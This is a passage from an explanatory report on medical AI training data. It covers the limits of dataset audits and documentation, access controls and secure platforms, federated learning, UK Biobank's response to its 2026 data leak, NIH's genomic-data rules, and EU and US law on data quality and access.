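G-AUDIT's most important limit is that it can score only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically find known shortcuts such as chest drains, but it can do so only if the dataset records which patients had a drain. According to The Jerusalem Post, rulers often appear in photographs from cancer clinics because doctors use them to track a tumour's growth. The audit can't score the rulers unless a column records their presence. Someone might still notice them by chance if a high score for image size led them to look at the photographs.

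Missing entries cause a similar problem. In the skin test, the researchers excluded every image that lacked any of the attributes. If older images or those from one clinic have less complete records, the audit may leave out the part of the dataset that contains the shortcut.

Many medical datasets lack the information needed to audit them. Physics World lists the scanner's brand and model, the imaging protocol, the angle of the X-ray and the hospital's location among the details that may be absent. Creators can add some missing information later by having people or software search the images for drains, rulers and ink, but they often can't recover a patient's ethnicity or the reason for a scan.

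### Whether documentation becomes box-ticking

Creators can fill in every heading without telling users anything useful. For example, "Some groups may be underrepresented" would be true of almost any dataset. A developer can act on a more specific entry, such as the one on missing ethnicity data at hospital B.

Alderman and colleagues anticipate this objection and describe their aim as "culture change rather than checklists". They want creators to write a reflective answer to each item instead of ticking yes or no, and users to treat an admitted limitation as a strength. This relies on goodwill, and Heinke and colleagues know of no career or funding rewards for documenting data well. Their Healthsheet for AI-READI, an NIH-funded diabetes dataset, took more than 15 people over two months to prepare.

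Repositories can make it harder for dataset creators to give vague answers. PhysioNet's editors check new submissions, and each dataset's page has a section for release notes. Galanty and colleagues found that PhysioNet's ECG datasets documented their versions thoroughly. But they found no specific PhysioNet guidelines for describing a dataset, and the ECG datasets were the least likely to explain how their creators had chosen the people who labelled the data. Creators may mostly supply what the form requires, although a comparison of 37 datasets can't prove this. Editors can spot an empty or evasive answer, but they would usually have to contact the hospital to discover a false one.

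Journals can refuse to publish a paper until its authors explain where the data came from. Reviewers could have applied the nine-item provenance check to the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables before publication. But such requirements have little effect unless someone enforces them. MICCAI, a medical imaging research society, requires its competition organisers to publish a link to their labelling instructions. Galanty and colleagues cite a study which found that 76% of MICCAI competitions from 2021 to 2023 didn't report those instructions adequately. Legal duties on data quality are more binding, but they apply mainly to companies that sell AI systems.

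These studies also did not test whether better documentation leads to fairer models. In Heinke and colleagues' survey, data users rated the formats useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations, but these were the opinions of 24 people who may have been unusually interested in the subject. A stronger test would give some developers a dataset with full documentation and others the same data without it, then compare their models' errors in each patient group.

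Stricter rules could also make the data less representative. A large teaching hospital may be able to spare 15 people for two months, but a small rural one probably can't and might decide not to share its data. Alderman and colleagues want funders to pay for the work. Repositories could also require only a few basic details, such as the source, dates, selection rules and labelling method, and use software to count the patients in each group and the missing values from the files.

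## Access controls, licences and law

Documentation helps honest users choose suitable data, but it can't prevent misuse, so institutions rely on access controls and contracts, backed by law. Most of these measures protect patients' privacy, but few address bias, and some make it harder to find.

### What each control stops

A click-through licence requires users to accept terms by clicking a button before they download the data. Honest users learn what the publisher forbids, such as selling the data or trying to identify patients, and the publisher gains a legal claim against anyone who breaks the terms. But the publisher often doesn't know who broke them. The licence also doesn't bind people who never accepted it, such as those who find an unlicensed copy or use a model trained on the data.

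Signed agreements with identity checks make users traceable. PhysioNet knows who has downloaded MIMIC-CXR and can bar anyone who posts it online, but it can't see what people do with the files on their own computers. Custodians can also penalise a user's employer. UK Biobank suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless with participants' data. Such penalties encourage institutions to supervise their staff, but they also cut off researchers who did nothing wrong.

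Some custodians also review the purpose of each project. NIHR BioResource (2026), which holds health data on British volunteers, examines the project, the researchers, their institution, the amount of data and the risk of re-identification, then releases only the minimum the research needs. A review can block a harmful or pointless study if the applicant describes it truthfully. But under this rule, a team that asks for X-rays to train a pneumonia model may not get the patients' ethnicity, which it would need to compare errors between groups. A hospital that reviews applications itself could also reject a study likely to embarrass it, which is a good reason to have an independent board decide.

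On a secure platform, researchers analyse records on the custodian's computers and take away only their results. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes the Five Safes, a widely used framework covering the data, the people, the projects, the computer system and the outputs. Many platforms control outputs with an "airlock", where staff or software check each file before it leaves. At Genomics England, staff confirm that the export fits a project registered at least a month earlier, then look for identifiers and make sure the data are de-identified or combined into totals.

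Checking exported files one at a time can miss a leak. Suppose a researcher exports a table showing that 12 patients in a district have HIV, then a second table that leaves out people born in March 1950 and shows 11. Each table looks harmless alone, but if only one patient in the district was born that month, the two together reveal that person's diagnosis.

Many platforms forbid users from publishing small counts. This can hide bias against the groups with the least data. *All of Us*, for example, does not normally let users publish a count between 1 and 20. If a model missed 9 of 25 Native American patients with a disease, a researcher could not publish the 9. Nor could she publish the model's sensitivity of 64%, because readers could work out the 9 from it.

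A platform also cannot control how people use the information they see on their screens. Genomics England forbids users from sharing logins or taking screenshots, and can ban a whole institution if one of its users deliberately breaches security.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave. A coordinator sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it for a while and returns the changed settings, and the coordinator averages them, usually in proportion to the number of patients:

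w = Σ (nₖ/N) wₖ

Here wₖ is the value of a setting at hospital k, nₖ is that hospital's number of patients and N is the total number of patients. The coordinator sends out the averaged model and the cycle repeats. If training gives a value of 0.2 for some setting at a city hospital with 9,000 patients and 0.8 at a rural hospital with 1,000, the average is 0.26. The shared model stays close to what suits the city, so it may still work poorly for rural patients.

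In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ittai Dayan and colleagues used federated learning at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The shared model's AUROC was on average 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites. Federated learning can also include hospitals that would never release their records, which could make the training data more representative.

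Federated learning doesn't fully protect privacy, because researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that participants send back. Hospitals can add random noise to their updates to prevent this, but noise tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, because the model has fewer examples of them to learn from. Federated learning also makes errors in the data harder to find. The radiologists who found wrong labels in MIMIC-CXR had to look at the X-rays, and outsiders can't do that when the images stay inside each hospital.

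### Which controls would have prevented past misuse

The table applies three of these controls to earlier cases. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has tested the controls against each other.

| Case | Identity checks | Review of purposes | Secure platform with output checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic papers based on NHANES | Little effect | Might block some | Little effect |
| Papers on race and intelligence based on ABCD data | Little effect | Failed, because the applicant misdescribed his plans | Little effect, because such papers need only summary results |
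| UK Biobank records posted on GitHub | Help to trace who posted them | Little effect | Would stop most |
| UK Biobank records offered on Alibaba's marketplace | Failed, because people used colleagues' accounts | Little effect | Would stop most |

A secure platform is good at preventing people from copying records, but its airlock would let a false claim about an ethnic group through.

### UK Biobank's new export checks

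After the Alibaba listings in April 2026, UK Biobank planned to limit the size of the files researchers could export and to monitor exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). A size limit alone is a weak barrier, because a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 500,000 people takes up only 62.5 kilobytes, less than many chart files.

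UK Biobank's Oversight Committee recommended stricter measures in June. UK Biobank will now check every file of results before it leaves the platform, by hand at first and with an automated system from early 2027. It had 28,582 researchers to notify when it closed the platform. If each exported one file a month and each check took 15 minutes, the work would need about 48 full-time staff, which helps explain why UK Biobank expects manual checking to have limited capacity.

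Once the checks are in place, someone with a borrowed login could still photograph the screen, or disguise records as results well enough to fool a checker. The committee was therefore too confident when it wrote that an incident like the one in April "should no longer be possible". Copying half a million records in these ways would be much harder, though, and the checks should also catch most accidental leaks.

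Researchers will regain access to the platform only if their institution has completed its training and annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says the platform will also restrict uploads from untrusted sources. These conditions give UK Biobank some power over the copies institutions downloaded before 2024. An institution that no longer needs the platform has less reason to cooperate, and the committee wants audits to confirm that old copies are gone.

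The closure has lasted much longer than planned. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, then in September. On 22 October its chief executive announced that an independent security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and health data bodies, according to the Caixin news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). When the report appeared in mid-November, the closure had already outlasted the six-month extension UK Biobank had given every project.

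UK Biobank has also stopped accepting new projects and hopes to resume in late 2026. In May it stopped considering requests to download data, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027.

The UK government has since set expectations for other collections in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance published in July 2026 for government-funded holders of such data. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, welcomed the guidance. According to its *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance calls for secure platforms and controls on access from abroad.

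Controls on foreign access could exclude many legitimate researchers. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that one in five successful applications to UK Biobank came from China, and that this worried intelligence officials in 2025.

### NIH's security rules and the ban on sharing models

NIH tightened its rules in 2025, before *The New York Times* reported the misuse of ABCD data in January 2026. Researchers must now keep NIH's controlled genomic data on computers that meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information.

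The rule has delayed research that doesn't use genetic data. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, describes what happened to Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville. Lynn wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study, but the new standard applied to anyone who wanted any of its data. His university had no suitable servers, so his group lost access for two months before finding a limited, temporary workaround. One laboratory's experience can't show how much research the rule has delayed overall, but it suggests that releasing the scans separately from the DNA, under lighter rules, would be an improvement.

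The standard would not have prevented the papers on race and intelligence, because it protects data from intruders, and the researcher in that case had NIH's approval.

NIH has also restricted how researchers use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other data such as DNA sequences, with human genomic data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) explains that researchers may not share generative models they trained on human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories, or the parameters of those models. They also may not give such data to public AI tools, for example by pasting a participant's genetic variants into a public chatbot.

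Researchers can still train these models, but only with NIH's approval, and must not keep them after the project closes, according to WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence*. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, adds that researchers may renew an expiring project to continue using the model.

NIH's reason is that generative models may memorise their training data and leak them. If only one participant has a rare stretch of DNA, a model might learn it exactly and reproduce it for a user who enters the sequence before it. Removing names would not solve this, because DNA can identify a person or their relatives. Anyone could download a shared model without passing the checks that protect the original data.

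But the ban also prevents outsiders from testing the models. If one worked badly for people of African ancestry, researchers elsewhere would have to get the data and train their own version to find out. NIH described the ban as a temporary pause and has asked researchers for their views on privacy-preserving methods. One possibility is to keep a model on a secure platform where approved outsiders can test but not copy it.

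Access to NIH data also depends on where a researcher works. The University of Pittsburgh says NIH has barred access to its controlled repositories from "countries of concern", a US list that includes China and Russia. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed common rules for deciding which kinds of human data need controlled access. These rules could affect future releases well beyond genetics.

### Does restriction do more good than harm?

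In the Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data*, Lauren Hammer Breslow and Vanessa Smith argue for tighter control because a person's DNA stays the same for life and a child can't agree to a lifetime of exposure. They cite the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave DNA in the early 1990s for research on diabetes. Scientists later used it to study subjects the tribe considered taboo, which caused harm without any names having to leak.

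Breslow and Smith want US ethics boards to stop classing DNA studies as "minimal risk", which they say reflects how easy it is to take a sample rather than how sensitive the information is. They also want repositories to verify applicants, audit them, make the data harder to copy and give children's DNA extra protection. They warn that fear of misuse will deter volunteers and skew the datasets.

They are right that nobody can undo a leak once others have copied the data. Evidence that leaks drive volunteers away is weaker. Few UK Biobank participants withdrew after the Alibaba listings. UK Biobank says earlier news reports about insurers' use of the data led 31 people to withdraw, and reports about researchers in China led 166 to withdraw. People who have yet to volunteer may react more strongly. The ABCD and UK Biobank cases also happened under controlled access, so they can't show how much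 worse open release would have been.

Charpignon and colleagues argue the opposite, that releasing data lets a wider range of people look for bias. They found that 8.6% of US-based authors on intensive-care papers using MIMIC or eICU worked at minority-serving institutions, compared with 5.6% for papers using private data. Authors from poorer countries were also more common on the MIMIC and eICU papers. This fits their argument, since researchers without a large hospital of their own have few other sources of such data, although the study did not count discoveries of bias.

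Supporters of open data also argue that most bias audits needed public data. Nobody seems to have counted how many did, but some of the best-known audits relied on different kinds of access.

| Finding | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray models miss more illness in some groups | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 | Credentialed, free for research, open |
| Models trained only on men do worse for women, and vice versa | ChestX-ray14, CheXpert | Open, free for research |
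| Many X-ray labels are wrong | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert | Credentialed, free for research |
| Pulse oximeters miss more low oxygen in Black patients | Hospital records, eICU | Private, credentialed |
| Volunteers are healthier than the population | UK Biobank, national statistics | Controlled, public |
| An algorithm that predicts spending understates Black patients' needs | One hospital's records | Private |
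| A commercial model misses most sepsis cases | One hospital's records | Private |

In most of these cases, researchers outside the institution that collected the data could get at least some of it. This supports giving outsiders access, but not necessarily unrestricted download, because the MIMIC databases, eICU and UK Biobank are all limited to users whose identity has been checked. The last two audits used private records, and only people with access to a hospital's systems could have done them. The list probably understates the bias in closed data, because researchers can audit only the data they can get. A lack of findings about private datasets is therefore no evidence that they are fairer.

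Access restrictions may fall hardest on poorer institutions, which is plausible but poorly measured. A large university can share the cost of a compliant server among hundreds of projects, while a small college might need one for a single study. Secure platforms spare researchers from buying powerful computers, but UK Biobank normally charges for storage and computing, which may be a problem for a group that has its own machines and little cash. UK Biobank's freeze on new projects also excludes anyone who didn't already have one, however careful they are.

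Much of the disagreement disappears when the type of data is clear. A chest X-ray without a name is hard for a stranger to link to a person, and researchers have found many errors by looking at the images. A genome or a dated list of hospital visits is easier to link to someone, and researchers can do many analyses of such data on a platform. People can also support both tighter security and sharing. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre backed ending downloads of UK Biobank participants' records, but stressed that discoveries depend on researchers worldwide being able to study them.

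Biosecurity researchers, including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, have proposed a similar division for data about pathogens. Most biological data would stay open, but researchers would need to pass identity checks or use a secure platform to access a small class of new data that could help an AI model assist someone in causing an outbreak. Removing names would not reduce this risk, because the concern is harm to the public rather than patient privacy. The main difficulty is defining the class narrowly enough that laboratories in poorer countries, which often face outbreaks first, can still get the data they need. These proposals would barely affect the hospital records and scans used in most medical AI.

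### Data quality and access under EU law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The company that puts the system on the market must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also check the data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

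The Act's requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses that it lists directly, such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, makers of AI medical devices do not yet have to comply with Article 10. The European Commission has also proposed leaving AI medical devices mainly to device law, which could weaken the link to Article 10 before it applies to them.

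Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't bind someone who only publishes a dataset, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. A company that trains a product on a public dataset has to judge whether the data are good enough, so it may favour datasets with thorough documentation. The article also lets companies use sensitive details such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. But they cannot pass those details on to others, so this permission won't help outside auditors.

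The European Health Data Space regulation has been in force since March 2025. From March 2029, it will require hospitals and many other data holders to make health records available for approved research, including the training and testing of AI. The requirement will extend to genetic data in 2031. Researchers will apply to a national body for access and work on a secure platform, from which they can download only anonymous results. Patients can opt out, and the regulation prohibits using the data to set insurance premiums or to advertise.

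The regulation also requires publicly funded datasets to carry a quality label, with information on which population they cover. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring dataset holders to report on representativeness, but holders can comply by disclosing gaps in coverage without filling them.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital needs a legal basis to release records that someone could reasonably link to a patient, even if it has replaced the names with codes. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so hospitals have a reason to remove details that auditors need to check for bias.

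### Device and discrimination law in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates companies that sell medical devices, including software that analyses medical images. According to Hill, the evidence a company needs depends on what it claims its device can do, and regulators include claims made in advertisements and social media posts. The FDA has also recognised a risk-management guide for AI devices that lists selection bias and proxy variables among the hazards to consider.

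Draft guidance that the FDA issued in January 2025 goes further, recommending that companies describe where their training and test data came from, test on data independent of the training data, and report performance by characteristics such as age, sex and race. Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding, although a company that ignores it may find it harder to get authorisation. None of this applies to someone who publishes a dataset without selling a device.

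US anti-discrimination law applies to hospitals that use these tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers most hospitals. Under a 2024 rule, these hospitals must not discriminate through the tools they use to support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

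A hospital carrying out this duty by searching for tools that use race as an input would have missed the algorithm that predicted spending, because it did not use race. The general ban could still apply, but someone would have to notice the problem first. Enforcement may also be weak, because an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that seem neutral but disadvantage one group.

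| Law | Whom it binds | Does it reach someone who only publishes a dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Companies that market high-risk AI systems, once it applies | No |
| European Health Data Space | Holders and users of health data, mostly from 2029 | Yes, if they hold data it covers |
| GDPR | Anyone handling data about identifiable people, with few exceptions | Yes, unless the data are anonymous |
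| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Yes, if they are one of these and the data are identifiable |
| US medical device law | Companies that market devices | No |
| Section 1557 | Health programmes with federal funding | Not for publishing alone |

These laws therefore leave a gap for datasets that are anonymous, invented or of unknown origin. They generally don't require someone who uploads a table of supposed stroke patients to Kaggle to show that the patients exist, that the labels are right or that the data represent anyone.
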